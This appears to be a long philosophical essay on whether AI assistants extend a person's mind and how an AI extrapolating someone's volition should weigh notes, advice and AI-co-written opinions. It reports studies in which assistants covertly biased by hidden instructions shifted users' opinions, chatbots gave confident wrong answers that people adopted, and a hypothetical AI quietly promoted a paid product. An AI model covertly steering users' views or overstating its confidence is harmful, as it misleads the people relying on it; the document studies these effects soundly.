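This kind of lookup can fail in ways that the owner of a notebook wouldn't expect. Smart and colleagues stored Clark's work once as paragraphs and once as whole sections. When they asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the system answered correctly from the paragraphs but failed to recognise from the sections that he had a cat, because a brief mention hardly affects the numbers that represent a long stretch of text. Clark and Chalmers become reluctant to credit someone with a belief if she struggles to retrieve it and gets mixed results. Otto's assistant could likewise have a record of his resolve to leave his paintings to the school, yet fail to find it when he asks whether he has promised them to anyone. He could have kept turning the pages of a notebook, but the assistant may tell him that he has made no such promise.

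### The conflict over automatic endorsement

Otto relies on his notebook without verifying its entries, which is part of the reason it counts as his memory. In Clark's restatement of this condition, a person should trust the resource about as much as a clear memory, and shouldn't usually scrutinise it as they would another person's opinion.

Margondai and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a language model like this. They cite tests in which models rated their confidence at 80 to 100% whether or not they were right, and a theoretical result by Kalai and Vempala that even well-calibrated models must make up some rare facts. They also cite work arguing that the usual training and testing methods reward confident guesses over admitting ignorance. The confidence tests date from 2024, and error rates vary between models and change with new releases. But facts about Otto's life are among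 the rarest, so a model that answers questions about him without checking the store is probably guessing.

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. He argues that trusting generative AI doesn't give people knowledge because it is an *unsafe* source, which means roughly that the beliefs they form from it could easily have been false even when they are true.

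Users meet the extended mind thesis's condition of automatic endorsement only if they believe whatever the assistant produces without checking it, so the thesis best fits people who use assistants badly. Margondai and colleagues say that a language model someone uses well "is consulted, not extended", and they regard automatic endorsement as the main way human-AI teams go wrong.

They prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's idea of "AI extenders". A cognitive extender is an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to someone to enable or improve thinking, and all of its benefit is lost when the element is gone. An AI extender is one that runs on AI. Hernández-Orallo and Vold want the tool to be constant in a person's life, accessible and reliable, but they don't require the person to endorse its output automatically. In one of their examples, someone who knows a little of two languages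 uses an interactive translation program, leaves the easy sentences to it, works on the hard ones and corrects output that makes no sense. The person and the program translate much better together than either could alone because the person doesn't accept everything the program produces.

That seems right about abilities but is less helpful about wants. The definition covers what Otto can do only with the assistant. He may need the assistant to plan a trip, but if it always chooses the early train, that doesn't mean he likes getting up early.

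*Should We Discourage AI Extension?* offers a different solution, *epistemic integration*, as a way for people to extend their thinking into AI systems responsibly. The accompanying design and policy recommendations aim to make users more likely to notice when the extended process fails. Ordinary memory works a little like this. Inga trusts her memory of the museum's address without checking it, but when she only half-remembers a name, she feels unsure and looks it up. Otto could safely trust an assistant in the same way if its answers sounded doubtful when they were likely to be wrong, but the confidence tests suggest that the models they covered did this badly.

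Clark is more welcoming to generative AI than his earlier verdict on mobile Google might suggest. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that humans are by nature builders of hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see the threats and promises of the coming age. If he is right, there is little point in telling people to keep AI out of their thinking, and teaching them better habits of trust would be more useful. A resource can also be part of a hybrid thinking system without its contents counting as the person's beliefs. Otto can use a search engine to work out a route without believing every page it could have shown him.

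Otto should probably trust the assistant's functions to different degrees. He can reasonably accept his own stored words without checking them, provided the assistant gives them back unchanged. He might confirm the museum's opening hours before a long trip, and he should think about advice before he takes it. Automatic endorsement would then be sensible mainly for storing and returning his own words, which the notebook already did.

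### Content that Otto never endorsed

The fourth feature was that an entry is in the notebook because Otto once consciously accepted it. The assistant has this feature only when it returns something he asked it to keep. Suppose Otto mentions how much the new roof will cost. The assistant stores a summary, "Otto is worried about money", and when the dealer rings a week later, it advises him to sell the paintings. He had never consciously accepted the summary or the advice.

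Otto may not be able to tell which parts of an assistant's answer came from him. Clark and Chalmers quote Maureen McHugh's science fiction novel *China Mountain Zhang*, in which a computer system delivers information straight into the narrator's head. He asks, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" Otto can usually recognize his own notebook entries by the handwriting, but an assistant puts his old decisions and its own new suggestions in the same prose.

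Even the people who build such a system can find it hard to tell whether an answer came from its store. Smart and colleagues switched off Digital Andy's access to the store and left only an instruction to answer as Clark would. The model still did quite well. For instance, it correctly identified Otto, although under a standard prompt it had explained the Germanic origins of the name. Clark's work was apparently in its training data, so a good answer didn't prove that it had used the store.

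They call this the *redundancy problem* and approach it by imagining that Inga also carries a notebook, although she remembers the address. They see no reason to deny that the notebook is part of her thinking when she relies on it, but it would not be if she read the entry and then ignored it. The same test applies to Otto's assistant. When it tells him that he would want the school to have his paintings, the answer might be based on his recorded resolve or on what people generally write about paintings and schools. The answer has a claim to be his only if it is based on his resolve.

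The app for Digital Andy has a "tracer" that lists the passages retrieved for each answer. A similar list could give an AI that later extrapolates Otto's volition the record of authorship it needs, provided the list also showed which entries Otto had dictated and which the assistant had written. But the list can't show which passages the model used, since a model may receive a passage and ignore it.

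### Updates, shared models and lost skills

The company that makes the assistant can change it overnight. Otto's stored notes stay as they were, but a new model now handles them, so on Wednesday he gets different advice about the dealer than he would have got on Tuesday. Tampering was only an occasional danger with the notebook, but the company replaces the part of the assistant that does the reasoning as routine maintenance. Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept that if such tools are part of the mind, nobody should interfere with them without permission. They also say that certification should cover what happens when an extender changes or stops working.

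The possibility of an update is a good reason to leave the assistant's advice out of a person's volition. Two men might have identical brains and stored notes, while one has the old model on his phone and the other has the new one. If an AI counted the advice each man would receive as part of him, it could conclude that one wants to sell his paintings and the other wants to keep them, only because an update reached one phone first. Neither man has decided anything, unlike the two men whose notebooks recorded different plans for their paintings.

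Otto's stored notes are his own, but the model that turns them into advice also serves millions of other people, and it would give anyone in his position much of the same advice. So even when its advice is good, it is poor evidence of what Otto in particular wants.

Relying on an assistant may also weaken abilities that people still have. The notebook made up for a memory that Otto had already lost, whereas an assistant can take over work that its user does well. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn of *atrophy*, in which someone who loses a tool is left less capable than before they started using it. Margondai and colleagues find the evidence mixed. After some clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But the study included only nineteen doctors,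 and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the rate. Reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators had improved students' skills. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI might be different because it takes over the composition of thoughts as well as storage and calculation. None of these studies measured whether people could still work out what they wanted, which is the ability that matters most for volition.

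### A tool or a second thinker

An assistant that gives advice seems more like a companion than a notebook. That alone wouldn't exclude it from Otto's mind, because Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mind can include part of another's. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs may do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. In a footnote they mention John Wooden, a basketball coach who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell rarely forgot one, and she would recognise people for him in the crowded lobbies at the American college championships they attended together.

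It is fairly natural to count Nell's knowledge of names as part of John's memory, but much less natural to count her opinions of those people as his. He might come to share them, as couples often do, but until then they are hers. Nell is certainly a second thinker, yet she can still extend her husband's memory. For extrapolation, then, it may not matter much whether an AI really thinks, and it matters more whether the AI is supplying a name or an opinion.

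Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish a person extended by a tool from one who works alongside a system and one whom a system replaces. They consider a tool's lack of autonomy crucial for it to count as an extension. A machine that translates a whole novel in one go doesn't extend anyone, because the person has handed over the job. If Otto asks an assistant for a route, rejects the bus because he likes to walk, and asks again, he is planning with an extender. If he tells the assistant to sort out his paintings and comes back to a finished contract, he has outsourced the decision. Present-day assistants can be used in either way. On this view, the more they can do unattended, the less of their work counts as extension, however much their users depend on it.

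Others classify the technology as a whole. Wojewoda (2026), in *The concept of the extended mind and artificial intelligence*, treats it as a human-made artefact that expands and complements human thinking. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) puts more weight on people's conversations with it, which give the machine the role of an assistant or even a master. It introduces the word "midtended" for a closer blend of the user's intentions with the machine's output. *From Notebooks to Institutions* treats notebooks and smartphones as extending thinking in a significantly different way from language and social institutions. An AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into either group, because Otto carries it like a notebook, but its advice draws on the writing of a whole society, selected and adjusted by a company.

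### The person as part of the machine

So far, Otto has been at the centre, with the notebook or the assistant added to him. Clark thinks extended thinking generally works this way. He writes that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound", in a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes and then challenges. In *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, Smart (2017) proposes a "mental flip". In what he calls *human-extended machine cognition*, a machine is at the centre and people carry out some of its processing steps, as they do in online projects that combine human and computer work.

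Smart doesn't think every machine that relies on people is a case of this. Amazon and Netflix base their recommendations on what customers have bought or watched, and Google's PageRank ranks web pages using the links that people make between them. In his view, these people make the machine's problem easier without being part of the machinery that solves it. He compares this with the embedded cognition that Rupert defends for human beings.

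Looking at where a process starts and ends helps show which part extends the other. When Otto wants to see an exhibition, the process starts and ends with him, since he consults the notebook and then walks to the museum. In Digital Andy, it starts and ends with the app, which receives the question, searches the store, calls the language model and displays the answer. Smart and colleagues ask why we should regard the app as part of the model's extended thinking rather than the model as part of the app's. Mainly for this reason, they conclude that Digital Andy is not a good example of an extended AI, although they say in a footnote that the three of them don't all agree on how much the point matters. Systems in which the model decides when to look something up avoid this problem.

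They also consider George, a helper who looks things up for Otto. If George does this at Otto's request, or watches for what Otto will need, the beliefs could still be Otto's. The same might be true with an AI assistant that reminds Otto about the dentist without being asked, since the reminder is for an appointment he made.

This is harder to say of an assistant that handles Otto's letters overnight, drafts the replies and asks him in the morning to approve them all. The assistant starts and finishes the process, and Otto is one step in it. Companies may have a reason to arrange work this way. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that companies could use people extended by AI, whom they call extended "zombies", to get around rules that forbid fully autonomous systems or require a human in the loop.

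Otto still has his own wishes when he becomes a step in a machine's process, just as a clerk does when stamping forms. But if he approves fifty letters in a minute, his approvals are very weak evidence of what he wants, and in that sense his volition is diluted. An AI that treated every approval as a considered wish would mostly be learning about the assistant's drafts.

### Which functions could belong to Otto

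The four functions come out differently for a user as reliant as Otto:

| Function | Constant use and easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement | Treatment in extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in Otto's own words | Yes, if retrieval works | Reasonable | Yes | Part of the person |
| Search | Yes | Reasonable when little is at stake | No | Information |
| Advice | Yes | Unwise | No | Outside influence, unless he makes it his own |
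| Planning | Yes | Unwise for plans he hasn't read | Only for aims he set and plans he adopted | Divided |

Stored notes have the strongest case for counting as part of Otto's mind, nearly as strong as the notebook's, but only if Otto chose to record them. The summaries the assistant writes about him belong with its advice, even though they are stored in the same place and may be accurate.

The case for counting search results as part of a person's mind is weak, but this makes little difference, because the AI that extrapolates the person's volition can correct the results just as it would correct a wrong address in the notebook.

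The assistant's advice has the weakest claim to count as Otto's own thinking. When the assistant tells Otto that he would be happier selling the paintings, it is answering the same question that the AI is trying to settle about him. He hasn't endorsed the answer, and he can't check it as he could check an address against a street sign. The assistant might also have given different advice before its last update. If Otto thinks it over, talks to the school and decides to sell after all, the decision has a much stronger claim to be his. The AI shouldn't discard it merely because a machine suggested it, since people also take advice from friends. If he only says "fine" and gives it no more thought, the AI has much less reason to treat selling as something he wants.

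A plan falls between a note and advice because it mixes Otto's aims with the assistant's choices. He may have said that the paintings should go to the school before the summer, while the assistant picked the solicitor and the date and added a clause that lets the school sell them. The aim is his, and the solicitor and the date are details that the assistant can revise when it knows more. But the clause conflicts with his resolve that nobody should ever sell the paintings, and if he never read it, approving the plan doesn't make the clause his wish. If he reads the plan, strikes out the clause and tells the assistant to keep the corrected version, that version becomes one of his notes.

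## Opinions formed while writing with an AI

Otto can read his assistant's advice in full before he decides what to do about it. Software that completes people's sentences as they type gives them less chance to decide, because its words appear while they are still working out what to say. *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) starts with an example of this between two people. A conference speaker is giving his opinion of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. He finds the work inspiring but can't think of the word for what is wrong with the writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker thanks the colleague and finishes his sentence with it.

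Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that the speaker held this opinion and made the word his own by accepting it. This seems right if he recognised "abstruse" as the word he had been looking for. But if he was only vaguely dissatisfied with Deleuze's style, he might have accepted "pretentious" just as readily, and left the conference with a harsher opinion than he had when he arrived.

### Between intending and extending

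Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo expect AI systems to make more and more suggestions like the colleague's. They call the result *generative midtended cognition*, developing a word that Barandiaran introduced in an earlier paper. Midtension occurs when a generative system's contributions become constitutive of a person's intentional production of something, such as a text or a drawing, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the product.

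"Constitutive" means that the contributions are part of the creative process and don't merely affect it. Adams and Aizawa insisted on the same distinction in Otto's case. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe two loops. In one, a person writes something, reads it back and revises it. In the other, the AI adds a word to the text and uses the longer text to choose the next word. Both loops must run at once, and the person must also adopt what the AI produces as part of what she is making. They say she may do so because she would have produced the same thing herself, given more time or more reading, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that her own standards are lower than the machine's. A sentence she adopts can therefore meet the definition without being good evidence of what she thinks.

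The "mid" places this kind of thinking between intended and extended thinking. A person *intends* something when the direction comes from within. Her thinking is *extended* when outside things contribute to it, but the usual examples, like Otto's notebook, are passive. Even a potter's clay, which affects the shape of the pot by how it responds to the hands, doesn't anticipate their next movement. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo write that with generative AI the clay is starting to shape itself by anticipating the potter. They see something similar in jazz musicians who improvise together, but they don't call the exchange with an AI system social thinking because they don't consider the system an autonomous agent. In their view, the purposes of the people whose work trained it give its output structure, but it has no purposes of its own. One could dispute that about today's AI systems and still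 accept the contrast with the notebook.

They also explain why a feeling of control can be misleading. When people use a tool without noticing it, the tool is normally doing only what they intend. A smart racket that corrects a player's strokes can feel just as effortless, even though some of the movement comes from the racket.

Midtension, in which a person and a machine build the same sentence together, varies in width and depth. *Width* is the amount of context the system responds to, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. *Depth* is how finely the two contributions are interwoven. At the shallow end, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call *conversation*, the AI delivers a finished text, such as a whole email. At deeper levels it contributes sentences and paragraphs, then single words, then letters or small movements that people hardly notice. At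 the deepest level, which they call *introtension*, the system would connect to the body or the brain. Midtension lies between conversation and introtension.

A wider system should suit its user better, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that this can make the result more authentic. But the company that tunes the system can also make it serve the company's own interests. They imagine a diner whose AI glasses have data on his tastes and what he is eating. When he hesitates over the wine, the glasses quietly suggest "Txakoli Generative". It is one of three wines he might have chosen himself if he had noticed them on the list, but only its makers had paid for promotion.

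### An assistant that takes sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether something similar can happen with opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post in a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. About a second and a half after they stopped typing, the assistant showed a suggestion, which they could accept word by word, swap for a different one or ignore. For 508 of them the assistant argued that social media is good for society, and for 491 it argued the opposite.

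The bias came from a hidden instruction to the model. In early tests, the model's suggestions began to favor the other side when writers argued strongly for it, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. After this change, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

Independent judges labelled the opinion in each sentence of the posts. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains part of this, since the effect was largest among those who finished quickly. But the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes writing, and participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without accepting any text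 from the assistant.

The participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant shifted opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is a small effect by the usual conventions, but the task took only about six minutes. Only 10% of participants thought the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% when it disagreed. Most denied that the assistant had influenced their argument.

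The main weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, because they worried that participants would feel bound by their answers. They asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand. Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups should have given much the same answers, but these also differed slightly depending on which assistant people had used. Some participants seem to have adjusted their memory of the old opinion to fit the new one. So if an AI asks someone what she thought before an assistant influenced her, her answer may be wrong.

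### Warnings that did not help

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including most of the 2023 team, addressed this weakness in a larger study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments with 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some had an AI assistant that favoured the tests, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. People with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a five-point scale. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone probably don't explain the whole shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words.

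In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant completed the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while the control group did not.

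The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right after. Neither step reduced the shift in their opinions, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. According to Science News, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

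Williams-Ceci mentions three possible mechanisms, which the experiments could not separate. People may change their opinions to match what they have written, because the inconsistency bothers them. They may infer what they think from what they see themselves writing. Or the AI's arguments may be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey. The difference matters for volition, because someone whose opinion shifted in the third way might return to her old opinion once she remembers the other side's arguments. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so nobody yet knows how long the shift lasts.

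An assistant's bias doesn't always pass to its users. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes mixed findings on gender bias. In one study, German-speaking students who wrote peer reviews with an AI showed no bias, but the assistant apparently had none either. In another, by Baumler and Daumé, people wrote stories with a model that suggested words contrary to gender stereotypes, but the stories were still stereotyped. Single words may be too weak to change a habit like stereotyping, whereas the assistants in the opinion experiments supplied whole arguments.

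### How a suggestion becomes the writer's idea

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the writing process in *Reactive Writers*. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then interviewed each one while playing back a recording of the session. They also reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment.

People usually began with their own memories, such as making friends during the pandemic. When a suggestion appeared, they stopped asking themselves what they thought and asked whether they agreed with it, which was an easy test to pass. One participant, P15, had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". After accepting a sentence, people often added examples from their own lives, which made the AI's point sound like theirs. Bhat and colleagues call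 this process *reactive writing*.

The recorded sessions fit this description. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had about four times the odds of writing about it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when Bhat and colleagues counted only the words participants typed themselves. Some of this could be because the assistant suggested topics the writer had already raised, but the two biased assistants also led randomly assigned groups to write about different topics.

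One participant found the AI's suggestions too positive and wrote against them, though its suggestions still determined what the argument was about. Another, P2, reviewed the session and saw that the essay had moved away from an originally neutral position, but commented, "I was fine with it." P2 had always felt able to undo the changes.

The assistants in these studies were told to take sides. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without such instructions. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version from the person's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63%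 of cases, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. Yet other people who read both versions thought the writers seemed more extreme and more confident in the AI version. Most writers had said they would not want to seem more extreme. Warning a new group about this effect made no reliable difference to what they edited or preferred.

AI assistance can also have the opposite effect. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that heavy AI use led to a 68.9% increase in the proportion of essays that took no side on whether money buys happiness. The difference may be because that question was open, whereas Röttger and colleagues had people state an opinion first. Both studies show dilution in the sense that a text someone had approved was weaker evidence of their opinion than one they had written alone. The biased assistants also caused a small amount of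 dilution in another sense, by changing what people thought.

A writer's feeling that a text is hers doesn't establish whether the opinion in it is hers. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites evidence that writing with AI can reduce this feeling, and that requiring longer prompts partly restores it. If prompt length can change the feeling, an AI needs another way to judge whether the opinion is the writer's own.

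### Endorsing an opinion

One well-known test comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 explained free will in terms of desires about desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something and a second-order desire as a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt calls it a *second-order volition* when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. This use of "volition" is narrower than Yudkowsky's. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that craving not to move him. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he does not endorse.

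Suppose Nora took part in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. A few weeks earlier, she had said she was unsure about the death penalty. Her assistant suggested arguments for abolishing it. She accepted a few, rejected others and added a story about a man who spent years in prison for a murder he did not commit. Now she leans towards abolition. She has reread her essay and is happy with it, and she wants this opinion to guide her vote.

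On Frankfurt's account, Nora's wish for abolition is her own because she wants it to move her, however she came to have it. This has some appeal, since it leaves Nora in charge of what she thinks now and doesn't treat her as a puppet because a machine helped with her essay. But the influence that changed her opinion may also have produced her endorsement of it. If people adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, they may become content with the new opinions for the same reason. P2's "I was fine with it" could be a considered judgement or a further effect of the assistant, and Frankfurt's test can't distinguish between them.

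### Asking how the opinion arose

John Christman proposed testing whether a person is autonomous in relation to a desire by looking at the desire's history. His first condition, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that she did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must also not come from something that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman later put more weight on whether she would feel alienated from the desire itself if she thought about how she came to have it. This version works better for a case he had noticed, in which someone loves being able to play the piano but hates how her teacher taught her.

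One could apply the test to Nora by showing her a replay of her session, as Bhat and colleagues did, and also showing her the hidden instruction and the opposing arguments. The opinion is hers if she still accepts it after careful thought, but not if she feels that somebody put it there.

The debriefing in the second experiment may not have done this for many participants. After participants learned about the bias, their opinions remained where the assistant had moved them. Perhaps some of them thought it over and decided that the arguments were good. But most people in the study had denied that the assistant influenced them at all, so many may have assumed that the debriefing applied to somebody else and never considered whether they accepted the assistant's effect on their opinions.

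Mele's own account also considers history, but differently. In his best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard and has come to value this through years of reflection. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but likes to do other things too. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values overnight. Both women now equally endorse their devotion to work. Mele thinks only Ann holds these values autonomously, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she can't shed.

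What happened to Nora was much milder. She read the suggestions, turned some of them down and can change her mind tomorrow. It would be an exaggeration to say that the assistant bypassed her judgement, although the shift among people who accepted none of the text suggests that some of the influence may not have passed through it. The three accounts give the following results for different versions of Nora, all of whom endorse the new opinion:

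| Version of Nora | Frankfurt | Christman | Mele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would keep the opinion after seeing the replay | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Would give it up after seeing the replay | Hers | Not hers | Probably hers, if she weighed the suggestions and can still change her mind |
| Would keep it only because the assistant has also changed how she judges such questions | Hers | Not hers, because something has distorted her reflection | Not hers, if the change bypassed her judgement and she can't undo it |

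Christman's test is the most useful of the three for extrapolation. It resembles asking whether Otto would cross out a notebook entry if he learned how it got there. It also fits the step Yudkowsky calls *knew more*, since the facts Nora would learn include how she formed her opinion. If learning this would make her give up the opinion, the extrapolation should leave it out, even if it is in some sense hers today.

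The third version of Nora is harder, because telling her more won't reveal the problem. The AI would have to know how she judged such questions before she used the assistant. Christman also acknowledged a general difficulty with asking what people would do in imagined circumstances. Nora's reaction to the replay, for example, might depend on something irrelevant, such as embarrassment at having been fooled.

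### Parents, teachers and friends

People also get opinions from their parents, teachers and friends, often without noticing. If an opinion didn't count as Nora's because an assistant suggested it, most of her other opinions wouldn't count as hers either.

Philosophers who write about autonomy have mostly tried to make room for this kind of influence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that social ties need not conflict with deciding one's own course of action. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) distinguishes two ways such ties might matter. Relationships might help cause autonomy, for example by teaching children to think for themselves, or autonomy might consist partly in a person's social surroundings or standing. Neither view gives us a reason to reject an opinion merely because somebody else suggested it.

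Values learned from parents can pass Christman's test, since many people keep them knowing where they came from. But the test excludes some human influence, such as that of a cult that cuts its members off from everyone who might disagree. So it makes sense to apply the same test to people and machines.

Suppose a friend did what Nora's assistant did. He sits next to her while she writes, and whenever she pauses for a second or two, he offers the next sentence. His sentences nearly always favour abolishing the death penalty, because somebody has told him to argue for that, but he doesn't tell her so. If she writes something in favour of the death penalty, he goes back to arguing for abolition without answering her. Most people would feel manipulated if they found out a friend had done this to them.

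Friends influence people under better conditions than an AI assistant does. Nora usually knows what her friends think and can allow for it. She can argue with them and sometimes persuade them, and they don't all agree with each other. These differences aren't absolute, since friends can have hidden motives and a well-designed assistant could disclose its leanings and offer arguments for both sides. But at present a person is more likely to know a friend's leanings than an assistant's, and one company's assistant may lean the same way for millions of users.

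A related objection is that there may have been no real opinion for the assistant to change. Many people have never thought much about standardised tests or fracking, and what they tell a survey may depend on whatever comes to mind. The second experiment is partial evidence against this, because the control group's opinions had not shifted after several weeks. The objection is stronger in Nora's case, since she had said she was unsure. The assistant settled a question she had left open more than it replaced an opinion. That is no more reassuring, because Yudkowsky wants an AI to keep options open where people have not yet chosen.

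### What an AI should make of Nora's essay

An AI that extrapolates Nora's volition would have to treat parts of the essay differently. The story about the innocent prisoner is hers, and so is any phrase she was already looking for when the assistant supplied it, as the speaker was with "abstruse". The AI can count both as part of her.

The argument about the Eighth Amendment is information. The AI can check it against the law and give the extrapolated Nora the arguments for the death penalty that the assistant left out. If the case for abolition still convinces her, it doesn't matter that she first read it in a biased suggestion.

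Some of the shift in opinion may come just from having written the sentences, and the AI should treat that part as an outside influence and remove it. For a whole group, the size of that part is roughly how much more opinions shifted among people who wrote with the assistant than among people who only read a list of its arguments, though the readers may simply have paid less attention. This comparison can't measure the effect in one person.

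The AI would also be wrong to treat Nora's essay and her survey answer as two separate signs that she favours abolition, because the assistant influenced both. If the AI had made the suggestions itself, this would be self-counting. The AI would do better to start from what she said several weeks earlier, which the researchers happened to have on record.

Most people have no such record, but they could make one. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI for help, so that he knows the idea started with him. If he dated and kept those notes, an AI could later compare them with the finished text.

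## Answers and decisions taken from a chatbot

Someone can paste a whole problem into a chatbot and copy the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this *cognitive surrender* when the person adopts the answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading in which the person keeps control of the problem, as when someone works out which sum to do and does it on a calculator.

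Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning done by an AI. They place it outside the self, though they think people may come to mistake its reasoning for their own.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Each participant faced seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

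Participants could use or ignore a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that appeared with the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. It included a short explanation with each answer.

In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants had no chatbot. The other 238 had one and opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, about half of the 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table gives the share of puzzles that people solved.

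| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

For the second experiment, the two chatbot columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice. In the other rows, they cover everyone who had access to it, including people who never opened it.

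In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by about 14 when they were wrong. Access also made people more confident. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every puzzle and found no reliable difference in confidence between puzzles with right and wrong advice. People were still more often correct when they felt surer.

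Time pressure lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that time pressure made people worse at telling good advice from bad. For people in a hurry, a correct chatbot more than offset the effect of having less time, as the 71.3% in the table shows.

Reward and feedback helped people resist wrong advice. With both, people who had opened the chatbot rejected its wrong advice 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and followed its right advice slightly more often. But they still accepted wrong answers more than half the time, even though they had money at stake and had just seen the chatbot make mistakes. Because the reward and feedback were given together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors, while people who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher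 on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### How often people followed wrong answers

Two figures from this work circulate, and they measure different things. The higher one comes from the first experiment alone, where participants followed the chatbot 79.8% of the time when they opened it and it gave a wrong answer. Shaw told PsyPost the figure was roughly 80%, and told Knowledge at Wharton that people who had consulted the chatbot adopted wrong answers "over 80% of the time", which is slightly too high.

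The lower figure, 73.2%, is for the same kind of trial across all the experiments. In 19.7% of these trials, people rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

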